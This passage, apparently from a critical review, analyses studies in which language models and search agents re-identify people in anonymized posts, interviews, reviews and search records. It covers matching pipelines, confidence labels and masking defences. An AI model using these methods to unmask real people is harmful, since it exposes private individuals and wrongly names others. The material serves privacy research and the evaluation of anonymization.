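First, a language model condenses each person's posts or career history into a short profile. An embedding model then turns each profile into a long list of numbers, so that profiles with similar content get similar lists. Comparing these lists takes little compute, so the attack can compare the LinkedIn profile with all 89,000 accounts and keep the 100 closest. Next, a fairly cheap model, Grok 4.1 Fast, reads the 100 profiles and picks one or none. If it picks one, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, judges whether the two profiles belong to the same person and gives a confidence score. The attacker accepts only matches that score above a chosen threshold.

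Lermen and colleagues compared this with two simpler attacks. One stops after the search and returns the closest account. Its confidence is the gap in similarity between that account and the next closest. In a made-up example, a closest account with a similarity of 0.82 would give low confidence if the next had 0.81, and much higher confidence if the next had 0.70. The other counts shared traits, such as a city, an employer or a programming language, and gives rare ones more weight. It adapts a 2008 method that linked anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews.

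The table shows recall when the threshold is strict enough to reach each level of precision.

| Attack | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared traits | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings, scored by the gap | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Full attack, GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| Full attack, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

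Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer made no difference at 90% precision but added nine points at 99%. The extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly by keeping wrong matches from getting the highest scores.

The last column depends on very few errors. A recall of 45.1% is 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones. For embeddings, 4.4% is 43 correct matches, and a single wrong one would have lowered precision to 97.7%, so the 4.4% is only the share matched correctly before the first mistake. A couple more errors with high scores can change such numbers a lot, which may be why the full attack got 33.0% at 99% precision, rather than 45.1%, in a separate test with the same number of candidates. Lermen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

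They also chose the thresholds using the same matches they were scoring. A real attacker has to choose a threshold in advance, and could easily end up with 97% precision when aiming for 99%.

### Where the tournament helped

The tournament of pairwise comparisons did very well in one experiment on Reddit and badly in another.

In the first experiment, Lermen and colleagues split each person's comment history in two, removed a year of comments between the halves, and treated the halves as separate accounts. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier halves to a pool of 10,000 later ones. Embeddings ranked the right account first for about 60% of people and among the first 15 for about 80%. Gemini 3 Pro chose from those 15, so recall could not go much above 80%.

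Similarity was much more useful for finding candidates than for judging which matches to trust. Lermen and colleagues took 10,000 earlier halves, only half of which had a match in the pool, and sorted them by the similarity of their closest candidate. This order was barely better than random at separating correct matches from wrong ones.

| Attack on the split accounts | Recall at 90% precision | At 99% |
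|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, scored by similarity | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro chooses from the top 15 | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| The same choices, ranked by tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament keeps every match the same and changes only the order in which the attacker accepts them, so the whole difference between the last two rows comes from better confidence scores. With these scores, the attacker could use nearly twice as many of the same guesses at 99% precision.

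The second experiment used 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The attack used only what they had written about films, and nearly half of them had mentioned just one film in both places. When GPT-5.2's stated confidence was used to decide which matches to accept, recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99% precision. For people who had mentioned ten or more films in both places, recall was 48.1% and 17.0% at the same precision levels. Stated confidence worked clearly better than the gap between the top two candidates.

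The tournament made this attack less effective. In a direct comparison at 90% precision, the attack recovered 3.6% of people using the tournament and 8.7% using stated confidence. At 99% precision, it recovered 0.7% and 3.1%, respectively.

A small model, GPT-5-mini, judged the tournament in both experiments. In the first, its judgments replaced a poor score, but in the second, they were measured against those of a much stronger model that had already reasoned at length about each match. The results therefore don't show whether comparing matches works better than rating them one at a time. Testing that would require using the same model for both methods.

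### Larger pools and missing people

A larger pool contains more people who resemble the target, but recall fell slowly as the pool grew. On the Hacker News task, the full attack's recall at 90% precision dropped from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Recall with embeddings alone fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. Each tenfold increase in candidates lowered the full attack's recall by about nine points, and extending that trend gives 45% for a pool of a million.

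For the split Reddit accounts, the same kind of line gives about 35% for a million candidates. Lermen and colleagues fitted the line to pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and then extended it a hundredfold, which they rightly call a coarse extrapolation. Every pool also contained the right account.

They separately studied what happens when some targets have no match. They ran the attack on the 5,000 split accounts with a match and another 5,000 without one, then used the base-rate formula to calculate recall at 90% precision for different shares of targets with a match. They report that recall stays at 9% or more even if only one target in 10,000 has a match. They conclude that the attack can confidently identify people even when matches are extremely rare.

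The experiment is too small to support a claim of 90% precision at a base rate of one in 10,000. With 9% recall, an attack reaches that precision only if it names somebody for at most one in a million people who have no match. One false name among the 5,000 people tested without a match would be a rate of 200 in a million, and precision would be about 4%. So the 9% must be the recall at a threshold that none of the 5,000 passed. No false names in 5,000 attempts is a good result, but the 95% interval for the true rate of false names still extends to 0.077%, or 770 in a million.

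The next table shows how low precision could be at that upper limit. It leaves out wrong names for people who do have a match, and including them would lower precision a little further.

| Share of targets with a match | Lowest precision consistent with no false names in 5,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 54% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% |

The data support the claim when about one target in ten has a match. The attack may well be precise enough when matches are rarer, but confirming this at a match rate of one in 10,000 would require running it on nearly four million profiles that have no match and getting no false names. Lermen and colleagues left the tournament out of this test. Its ranking depends on which other profiles are in the batch, so they would have had to rerun it many times, at great expense.

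Similarity sorted these profiles almost at random, yet some people stood out from all 5,000 without a match. These results are consistent because a score can be nearly useless for most people and still expose a few. For example, if 9% of the people with a match scored above everyone without one, and the rest were mixed at random, the AUROC would be only 0.545.

### High and Very High

Attackers can also ask for a verbal confidence label instead of a number. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tested such labels on models that could search the web. Like Lermen and colleagues, they had attacked real interviews published by Anthropic, but they had no record of the interviewees' identities to check the results against. So they had GPT-5.4-mini write 822 interviews about using AI at work, each containing facts about a real person who had answered questions under their own name on Reddit. They then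 removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty evaluators who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, which is about chance.

The test covered 15 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with or without web access. Models with web access could run up to ten searches, and Wen and Li removed any results from the Reddit forum where they had found the people. The five best combinations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews.

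For six configurations, keeping only the names labelled High or Very High raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. Some of that rise comes from how Wen and Li count, because a model could list several names for one interview and at most one could be right. DeepSeek-V4 Flash listed 2,087 names for the 822 interviews, so its precision before filtering could not have exceeded 39%. A better baseline is the share of interviews for which the model listed the right name, which was at most 48.3%. The improvement over that baseline is smaller but still large.

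The share of correct identifications that remained after filtering for confident names also varied by configuration, from 16.7% to 91.7%.

Wen and Li use "recall" in two senses. They define it as the share of interviews for which the right name appears among the candidates, but their chart of precision against recall uses the share of interviews with a High or Very High label, whether or not the name is right. This second quantity is usually called coverage. Kimi K3 with search had a coverage of 39.4%, and since more than 93% of its confident names were right, its recall in the ordinary sense was about 37%.

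The same confidence label can correspond to very different accuracy in different models. For the six configurations, names labelled Very High were right 7 to 22 percentage points more often than names labelled High, so an attacker could reasonably accept both. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, 97% of the names labelled Very High were right, compared with only 44% of those labelled High. An attacker who tested the labels on Kimi K3, then switched to Gemini and kept accepting names labelled High, would be wrong about most of them.

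More reasoning made some models' labels more reliable. For GPT-5 Mini, raising reasoning effort from minimal to high increased the precision of confident names from 44.2% to 69.2% and coverage from 11.1% to 29.6%. GPT-5.6 Terra's precision was already about 94%, and more reasoning increased only its coverage, from 29.3% to 36.0%.

### Professors, actors and false positives

People who link their own accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues accept that this inflates their recall, but they argue that the false-positive rate should be similar for real targets. They say a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an average profile than about a profile in their study. They conclude that when a strict attack names someone, the name is likely to be right in any setting.

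This conclusion doesn't follow even if the false-positive rate carries over, because precision also depends on how many people the attack identifies correctly. At the strictest threshold on the Hacker News task, the attack made 445 correct matches and four wrong ones. Suppose it also makes four errors on 987 people who are more careful, but correctly identifies only ten of them. Its precision falls from 99% to 71%, although it makes wrong guesses as often as before.

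The results by occupation in AgentDoxx show a very similar pattern. Across all configurations, 90% of confident names were right for professors and 48% for actors, while recall was 51% and 6%, respectively. These figures imply about six wrong confident names per 100 attempts for professors and six or seven for actors. The rate of wrong names was therefore nearly the same for both groups, as Lermen and colleagues would predict, but precision fell by almost half from professors to actors.

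Wen and Li suggest that professors are easy to find because their institution, field and publications together identify one person. Actors share their credits with large casts. A model's confidence is therefore weaker evidence that it has found the right person when it names an actor than when the same model names a professor with equal confidence.

The rate of wrong names may not always be so stable. Lermen and colleagues also tested their web-searching agent on two groups of Reddit users. It named the wrong person for 5 of 25 academics (20%) and for 1 of 36 people in a forum about software careers (3%), compared with 25 of 338 Hacker News users (7%). The Reddit groups are too small to show whether the rate differs between groups. The 95% interval for the academics, 9% to 39%, overlaps with the one for Hacker News.

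The bigger problem is that all 987 people in the LinkedIn test had an account in the pool, so the test doesn't measure how often people missing from the pool are given false names. The only direct evidence on that comes from a different task, which included 5,000 split accounts without a match.

### Turning off the search

Wen and Li ran four of their models with and without web search. Without it, Kimi K3 confidently named a person for 12.3% of interviews, down from 39.4%, and GLM-5.3 Flash for 5.6%, down from 35.2%. More than 93% of those names were still right. Both models were less sure when they could not check a guess, so their confidence labels remained useful.

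By contrast, DeepSeek-V4 Flash labelled 60.5% of its names High or Very High without search, up from 14.9% with search. It listed far fewer names, 440 instead of 2,087, so the number with those labels fell only from about 310 to about 270. The precision of its Very High label fell from 99% to 55%. An attacker who had learned to trust that label when the model had search would be wrong almost half the time when it didn't.

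Without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees from memory. Even with search, some answers that look like the result of research are guesses from memory that the model then checked. Wen and Li looked at whether a model searched for the person's name before any result had shown it. Kimi K3 did this in 22.4% of all interviews. When Wen and Li reran those interviews with search turned off, Kimi K3 still got 81% of them right. Of the people whose names it had apparently found in the results, it got only 25% right without search.

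Most failures occurred because the search never turned up the right person. Even in the best configuration, the right name appeared in the results for only 53.3% of interviews. When it did appear, the models answered correctly 91.2% of the time. Of the remaining answers, 81.6% named a specific wrong person, which is roughly 7% of all cases where the right name was in the search results. Such an answer can come with real web pages about a real person, which makes the mistake harder to recognize.

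### One text and no search at all

The newest experiments give the model even less information. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no search, list of candidates or other writing samples, and were told to give their best answer even when unsure. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used texts that had never been public or had appeared after most of the models were released.

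Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55.5% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also named the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments.

Fable 5.2 was underconfident on the recently published texts. Its stated confidence averaged 17%, but it was right 27% of the time. About a quarter of its answers had a stated confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right, which implies that only about 7% of the rest were. Its confidence was therefore inaccurate as a probability but separated right answers from wrong ones very well. The same was true of the invented attack C, although C's scores were too high. Someone who read Fable's "30%" as a probability would dismiss a name that is probably right.

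Some models made confident mistakes more often than others. Wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 80% made up 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2, 0.4% from Claude Opus 5.5, 3.3% from Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence of the five models tested and did very poorly on every type of text. These percentages are shares of all answers, not just confident ones, so they can make confident answers look more reliable than they are. For example, if Fable stated at least 80% confidence in only one answer in twenty, 6% of those answers would be wrong.

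Desai and colleagues also ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments. The model gave the same name all five times for 32.6% of comments, and the right name all five times for 25%. About 77% of the unanimous answers were therefore right, compared with about 30% of answers from a single run, so agreement is a useful but imperfect signal here.

A list of candidates helped too. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it that the reviewer had to be on the list. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. Some reviewers had opted out, so the list lacked the right name for 15.9% of the reviews. Those reviews account for two thirds of Fable's errors. When the reviewer was on the list, Fable was right about 90% of the time.

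A model's familiarity with a person predicted whether it would recognize that person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and had it rate its familiarity from 0 to 3. For Opus 5.5, this rating separated the Reddit accounts it could identify from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts.

This shows who is at risk, but it is less useful for checking a guess, because the ratings are for the true authors, whom an attacker doesn't know. The attacker could get a rating for the guessed name instead, but a model probably guesses familiar names most of the time, including when it is wrong.

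### Masked interviews

For their masking tests, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews, both easy and hard, that at least one of 12 configurations had identified. The average accuracy in this sample is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on interviews in general, but comparing accuracy between versions of the same interviews is useful.

| Version of the interview | Characters changed | Mean accuracy | Best single attacker |
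|---|---|---|---|
| No further masking | 0% | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Named entities masked | 0.42% | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Named entities masked, then paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| Identifying passages paraphrased | 0.91% | 48.4% | 72.7% |
| Identifying passages removed | 2.64% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Microsoft's Presidio, a standard tool, did the entity masking. It looks for names, places and similar items, but the clues that identified people were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the identifying passages, using records of what the attackers had searched for. After training, the model marked fewer characters than before, and its choices were much better targeted.

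According to Wen and Li, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews after entity masking. The best single attacker, Kimi K3, also scored 85.3%. Either the other eleven attackers identified nobody Kimi missed, or the first figure is Kimi's score alone and the share identified by any of the twelve is higher.

False details stopped every attacker on 44 of the 143 interviews and worked better than type labels or blanks, as they did when Maier and colleagues replaced names in court judgments. But several of the reasoning models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, treated them as transcription errors and kept their original candidate. In Qian's cyberattack reports, by contrast, a single false sentence almost always changed the model's judgement. The interview attackers may have been harder to mislead because they could search the web and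 compare the false detail with everything else they found about the person.

Paraphrasing also gave only partial protection in the tests by Desai and colleagues. After Gemini 4 Argon rewrote Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5 identified 10.4% of the authors, down from 16.8%. On a set of private peer reviews, the accuracy of both Opus and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%.

Wen and Li report no confidence labels for the masked versions, though they collected them for the originals. They also don't say how many of the lost identifications became wrong names and how many became no answer. These omissions matter most for the false details. If the models became less confident as they became less accurate, masking would mostly have led them to give no answer or a hesitant guess. But it would have led them to confidently name people who had nothing to do with the interview if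 they kept using the Very High label.

Wen and Li also left the text unchanged and told the models not to identify anyone. Mean accuracy fell to 21.6%, lower than with any change to the text, but this measures what the models wrote rather than what they could find. The models named nobody in 989 of 1,716 attempts, and in 37% of those the person's name had appeared in their search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was zero, although its searches had returned the right name for 62% of the interviews.

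## Tests on real data, where each match had to be checked

In nearly all the experiments so far, the researchers knew the right answers before the attack began. When the data are truly anonymous, an attack produces plausible names, which someone then has to check. Branson, Good and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, separate suspected matches from verified ones, which someone with access to the real identities has confirmed. They tried to identify 500 American patients from the anonymized report of an eye-drop trial and found six suspected matches, all with low confidence. The drug's manufacturer couldn't check any of them, because the clinics had sent it coded records without the patients' names.

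Many real targets also have no findable match. A patient may never have posted about the trial, or a scientist may have described a project that isn't published yet. If an attack returns no name for such a person, no one can tell whether it abstained correctly or missed a clue. If it does return a name, there will usually be plausible reasons for the match, because the model searched the web for people who fit the description.

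### Three attacks on the same interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing some identifying details. An AI interviewer had asked the 125 scientists in the collection to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output. This made the scientists unusually easy to identify, because a published paper lists its authors.

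Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists' transcripts that seemed to mention published work. A second model searched the web for each publication and labelled its confidence in each candidate from "very low" to "very high", with a short reason for and against the match. Li repeated the searches until no new candidate was labelled "very high". By then, seven transcripts had a candidate with that label. Li read each of these transcripts alongside the candidate publication and accepted six of the matches because the two texts agreed on many specific details, such as the methods, timeline and team make-up.

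In the seventh case, the scientist's main project was probably still under review, so there was no publication to find. The model instead found papers by largely the same group of authors, whose methods and earlier results fit the interview closely. It may well have found the right people, but Li counted the case as a failure. The six successes don't all identify one person, because Li was looking for publications. Unless a work has a single author, as a thesis does, any of its authors could be the interviewee.

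Lermen and colleagues gave their web-searching agent transcripts of 33 scientists talking about past research. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers checked the names by hand and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. The remaining nine give a precision of 82%, though the researchers say nobody can fully verify that figure.

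Before they built their benchmark, Wen and Li (the same Li as above) told GPT-5.4-mini to identify the interviewee in each of the 1,250 interviews. It returned a result with high or very high confidence for 124 transcripts. Only 61 of those results, about half, named an individual. Another 60 identified Anthropic's dataset instead, and three identified a business.

Repeating a search brings up different pages and, for someone with a common profile, such as a freelance 3D character artist, can bring up different people. Wen and Li therefore ran the attack up to four times on each transcript. They kept a name only if the same person appeared in at least three of four runs, with high confidence in at least two, and they dropped transcripts where different people got high confidence in different runs. Eleven of the 60 dataset cases produced a person's name on a second try, so 72 transcripts went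 through this process and 42 passed. Another match came from a separate attack that searched only for public works resembling those in the interview, not for a name.

| Study | Transcripts attempted | Matches put forward | Judged right | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 | 7 | 6 | Reading the transcript against the publication |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 | 11 | 9 | Reading the transcript against the person's academic profile |
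| Wen and Li | 1,250 | 73 | 43 | Agreement across repeated runs |

The success rates of 25%, 27% and 3.4% are not comparable. Li, and Lermen and colleagues, tried to identify only scientists who had talked about their research, while most people in the full set had no publication to find. As shares of all 125 scientists, their results are 5% and 7%.

### Why the true precision is unknown

Comparing a matched publication with the transcript again is weaker evidence that the match is correct than it seems, because the model chose the publication for its fit with the transcript. Details that the model didn't use in its search would be better evidence. Rereading can catch a candidate who contradicts the transcript, as it did with two of the eleven scientists, but it could miss a co-author or a colleague in the same laboratory, who would contradict very little of it.

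Li's rule for repeating the search also gives each transcript several chances to produce a false "very high". If a transcript with no findable match had a 5% chance of producing one in each run, it would have a 23% chance of producing at least one over five runs. Only the manual reading could then keep that error out of the final count.

The rule used by Wen and Li removes names that come up by luck, but not a wrong person whom every search finds, such as the best-known specialist in a small field. In the repeated runs by Desai and colleagues, about 23% of Claude Fable 5.2's unanimous answers were wrong. At that rate, about ten of the 43 verified matches would be wrong, though those runs had no web search, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Both attacks, one that asked for a name and one that didn't, found 26 of the 43 matches, which is somewhat reassuring. But both used the same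 transcripts and the same web, and GPT-5.4-mini did the confirming runs for both.

There is no measured accuracy for the labels used to select the first 124 transcripts. Wen and Li later built a benchmark, but they did not test GPT-5.4-mini on it, and a label's accuracy in one model doesn't carry over to another.

Both sets of matches are also small. Even if the researchers judged every match correctly, the 95% interval for precision is 49% to 97% for Li's seven matches and 52% to 95% for the eleven from Lermen and colleagues.

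Anthropic ran the interviews and might be able to check some of the names. Li sent Anthropic several examples the day after the release. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li does not report that Anthropic confirmed or rejected any match. All three teams withheld the names, since publishing them would expose participants or, where a match was wrong, implicate people who never gave an interview. This is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders can't compare the lists. Comparing them would reveal some errors, because two different names for one interviewee can't both be right.

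### A test with an answer key

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share anonymized search records with rival search engines. In a field test in autumn 2026, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues tried to identify people in six months of these records from six countries. They describe it in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026). In a motivated intruder test, a competent person with ordinary public resources tries to put names to anonymized data. Alphabet paid for the study and checked the matches against the correct answers, which the attackers never saw, but it did not design the attacks or take part in them.

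The records had no account or device identifiers and gave only the day and region of each search. Alphabet had removed queries containing rare names or terms and grouped at most three related searches into a "mini-session", so an attacker could not simply read through one person's history.

The team mostly started with people listed in the public programmes of conferences and other events. They collected each person's employer, languages, home town, hobbies and the week of the event. Google's model Gemini then looked for searches from the event's region and week that fit these details. For example, a visitor who speaks a minority language might look up the opening hours of the library in their small home town. This would identify the visitor only if nobody else in the region had a reason to make the same search that week.

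The team targeted 98,501 people and sent Alphabet 1,972 suspected matches. Alphabet compared each name with the account behind the search.

| Alphabet's finding | Suspected matches |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 93 |
| Wrong | 1,118 |
| Unclear, for example because the user had not signed in | 761 |

The 93 confirmed matches are 0.094% of the people targeted and 4.7% of the suspected matches, or 7.7% if we leave out the unclear ones. A match needed only one correct mini-session to count as confirmed. Of the mini-sessions that the team attached to these 93 people and Alphabet could check, 28% belonged to somebody else. Alphabet could tell only whose account a search came from, and people share accounts and devices.

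The team also worked in reverse, starting from 24 distinctive mini-sessions or groups of them and searching the web for the person. This produced two suspected matches, but nobody checked them because Alphabet accepted only batches of ten or more.

Team members reviewed 173 of the 1,972 matches before sending them. Alphabet confirmed 16 of these, found 84 wrong and could not settle 73. It confirmed 77 of the 1,799 matches sent without a final review. Precision was about twice as high with human review, although the two groups also differed in their targets and prompts. Li's six matches are probably more reliable than these, because an interview about a research project gives a reviewer much more to check than a set of three searches. People have also often judged wrongly in other tests with an answer key. d'Entremont and colleagues describe one by Britain's Office for National Statistics,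 in which staff made 81 claims about people in the 2021 census results. Most of the claims were about the staff's own family and friends, and only 40 were correct.

The work took 283 hours, or three hours and about €105 per confirmed match. The €105 excludes the charges for using Gemini and the time Alphabet spent on checking. An attacker without Alphabet's help would have spent the same money to get 1,972 names, 21 for every confirmed match, without knowing which were right.

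### How sure the reviewers were

The reviewers gave a confidence score to the 173 matches above and the two from the reverse attack, 175 in all. They used a five-point scale that Branson and colleagues had taken from earlier tests, along with a percentage range for each score.

| Score | Meaning according to Branson and colleagues | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–19%, a complete guess | 31 |
| 2 | 20–39%, not very confident | 19 |
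| 3 | 40–59%, uncertain | 67 |
| 4 | 60–79%, fairly sure | 40 |
| 5 | 80–100%, absolutely sure | 18 |

The mean confidence score was 2.97, and 58 matches, a third of the total, scored 4 or 5. d'Entremont and colleagues don't report how many matches at each score Alphabet confirmed, so we can't tell from this test whether matches with higher scores were more often correct.

The published totals suggest the scores were too high, at least if the reviewers meant them as percentages. If we take the middle of each range as the expected accuracy, about 86 of the 173 matches sent to Alphabet should have been right, but Alphabet confirmed 16. The scores would be accurate on average only if nearly all of the 73 unclear matches were also right.

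Scores that are too high can still rank matches well, and the results from Bremen, Germany, suggest that these did. Bremen is the only region in the published breakdown where people scored almost every match, 17 out of 18, and their mean score was 4.12. Alphabet confirmed five of the 18, a higher share than in any other region listed. The 156 scored matches from other regions averaged about 2.9, and Alphabet confirmed 11 or 12 of them. The reviewers seem to have been more confident where they were more often right, but this is only one city, and its targets may have differed from the rest. Even in Bremen, where the average score meant "fairly sure", nine of the 18 matches were definitely wrong. Branson and colleagues report that scores on this scale correlated with correctness in an earlier test.

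Gemini also scored its proposed matches from 1 to 5. For the 1,799 matches that went to Alphabet without human review, 91% of the total, Gemini's score was the only one. d'Entremont and colleagues left these scores out because nobody had calibrated them. Nobody knew how often the matches Gemini scored 4 were correct, or had reason to think that its 4 meant the same as a reviewer's. It made sense not to average the two kinds of score, but without Gemini's scores the test provides no evidence about the model's own confidence.

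Alphabet's findings could have shown how often matches at each confidence score were correct. The ethics board allowed the team to receive only totals for groups of matches, so that they would never learn which individuals they had identified. Grouping the matches by score would have followed this rule. The reviewers scored 18 matches five and 40 matches four, enough for a batch of ten or more at each score, and the team could have grouped Gemini's scores in the same way. Alphabet already broke its totals down by country, region and type of attack.

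### How the team set its risk threshold

Before the test, d'Entremont and colleagues calculated how many people a single team could identify before the risk was too high. They started from a 5% chance of re-identification per person, the strictest limit they found in existing standards for non-public data. They then lowered it because a test that counts only verified matches will miss some real ones. They assumed that errors in the data would make 10% of attempts fail and that only 23% of suspected matches could be verified, which reduced the limit to about 1% (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.23).

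They also assumed a 30% chance that a company receiving the data would attack it deliberately and a 12.6% chance of a data breach. If $V$ is the share of people whom attackers could identify once they had the data, the limit requires

$$1 - (1 - 0.3V)(1 - 0.126V) \le 0.01,$$

which gives a $V$ of at most 2.35%. Finally, they assumed that five teams would attack independently. A simulation put the limit for each team at 0.47%, about a fifth of the total. The measured rate of 0.094% is a fifth of that limit, and d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the risk of linking people to their searches is insignificant.

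The conclusion still holds under some changes to the assumptions. Raising the chance of a deliberate attack to 50% lowers the limit to 0.32%, which is still well above the measured rate. Lowering the limit to 0.094% would take about 25 teams instead of five.

The 761 unclear matches matter more. If all of them were right, the rate would be 0.867%, almost twice the limit. About half would have to be right for the rate to reach 0.47%. That seems unlikely, because only 7.7% of the matches with a clear result were right. If the unclear ones were right equally often, the rate would be about 0.15%.

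The 23% is the weakest number in the calculation. Branson and colleagues derived it from earlier studies, and it agrees with their pooled counts of 50 confirmed matches out of 217. The other 77% therefore includes wrong matches. But d'Entremont and colleagues use the figure to allow for correct matches that nobody can verify, which is a different quantity. This probably makes their limit too strict, so correcting it would not overturn the conclusion.

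### Findable people and people found

Field tests include people whom an attack could never find, whom benchmarks usually leave out. This is a large part of why re-identification rates are so much lower in the field, and it makes the 0.094% more relevant to the public than recall on a benchmark. But the figure depends on both the share of targets who made an identifiable search and the share of those people whom the attack found. If 1% of the targets were findable, the attack found about 9% of them, and a better model could find many more. If only 0.1% were findable, it found nearly all of them. Alphabet checked only the names that the team submitted, so we can't tell from its check how many targets were findable.

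The ethics rules also excluded attacks on friends and relatives, so the tests didn't cover attackers such as a former partner, who might recognize searches that would mean nothing to a stranger. But the team chose people with detailed public profiles, and most people are probably harder to find.

If volunteers let researchers attack their real interviews or searches and then said which guesses were right, the researchers could calculate precision at each level of confidence. They could also ask the volunteers whom the attack missed whether their records contained anything that might have identified them. Recall would probably be higher for volunteers than for everyone else, as with the Hacker News users who had linked their own profiles.

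## Using confidence to judge how serious a leak is

Suppose an attack fills in the masked patient names in 1,000 medical letters and gets 50 of them right. If those 50 guesses have the highest scores, the attacker has a list of 50 correctly named patients. If the scores don't separate right guesses from wrong ones at all, the attacker has a list of 1,000 names, 950 of them wrong. Top-1 accuracy is 5% in both cases. The second leak is less serious, but how much less depends on what someone can do with such a list, now or later, and on what happens to anyone it wrongly names.

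### When the attacker can't tell which guesses are right

There is a good case that low confidence is real protection. Many ways of exploiting personal information cost the attacker something when the guess is wrong. A blackmailer who writes to the wrong person gets no money and may get a visit from the police. If a right guess brings a gain $g$, a wrong one costs $c$, and a guess is right with probability $p$, acting on it pays only when

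$$p\,g > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+g}.$$

If a letter to the wrong person costs the blackmailer four times what a letter to the right person brings in, a letter is worth sending only when $p$, the probability that the name is right, is above 80%. If every name on the list has a 5% chance of being right, no letter is worth sending, even though 50 of the names are correct.

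Low confidence also lets the target plausibly deny the claim. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) includes this deniability in a measure of risk that compares an attack's precision with that of a baseline guess. Its suggested limit is reached when the attack closes about half of the gap between the baseline and certainty. An attack that raises precision from 5% to 54% is close to the limit. Nearly half of its guesses are wrong, so a target can still say that the guess about them is wrong. An attack that raises precision from 90% to 95% is also at the limit, because the attacker could already guess almost as well without it.

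Gusain and Leith (2023), in *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text*, apply a similar idea to masking. If a masked sentence has many plausible completions, the original is hard to pick out. They masked the last word of "he was stationed at singapore", and the five best completions from the language model BART included Gettysburg and Knox but not Singapore. Gettysburg had a confidence value of 0.49, but the five values add up to 2.64, so 0.49 doesn't mean a 49% chance. Their attack tried to recover the category of a text, such as whether a film review was positive, so it doesn't show how well having many plausible completions hides a person's name.

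The rewriting method of Staab and colleagues made GPT-4 less confident even in the guesses it still got right. If low confidence protects people, the method protects them more than its accuracy figures suggest.

The argument fails when mistakes cost little. A scammer who emails 1,000 guessed addresses loses almost nothing on the 950 that bounce or reach a stranger. If a wrong email costs a ten-thousandth of what a victim brings in, acting is profitable whenever $p$ is above about 0.01%, which is far below the 5% in this example.

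Low average confidence also doesn't protect a person whose own score is high. Under the 2025 measure, an attack with 96% precision is acceptable if it works on only one target in a thousand, on the grounds that such a low chance of success gives the attacker little reason to try. In a collection covering a million people, such an attack would produce about 1,000 guesses, nearly all of them right. An attacker who can cheaply run a model over the whole collection has plenty of reason to try.

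### Right guesses that nobody can pick out yet

An attacker can keep the list of 1,000 names until a better sorting method is available. One such method, a tournament, nearly doubled the usable matches when Lermen and colleagues tried it on the split Reddit accounts.

A later attacker may also be able to check guesses that the first one could not. In its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might try to identify someone. These people often know things that a stranger can't look up. A colleague who remembers when somebody was off sick might immediately pick the right name out of twenty. The EDPB also says that re-identification usually becomes more likely over time, as techniques improve and more outside information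 becomes available. These are reasons to count the 50 right guesses in full, whatever their scores.

But some correct guesses don't depend on the leak. An attack that answers "male" for every writer will be right about half the time in a balanced group. In the guidelines' example, someone might infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. This may be true, but the inference doesn't rely on Connor's data. To detect such cases, the EDPB suggests producing the released data in two versions, one with the person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well on both, it comes from general knowledge. Furukawa and Oprea used much the same logic when they attacked a model before and after fine-tuning.

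How an attacker could later check a guess also matters. If the only way to check a guessed birthday is a list of birthdays, an attacker who gets the list no longer needs the guess. A guessed phone number is still useful, because the attacker can check it by calling but could never have found it by calling numbers at random. So I would count a correct guess that the attacker can't yet recognize as correct if it beats the baseline and is much easier to check than to find from scratch.

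### Wrong guesses about real people

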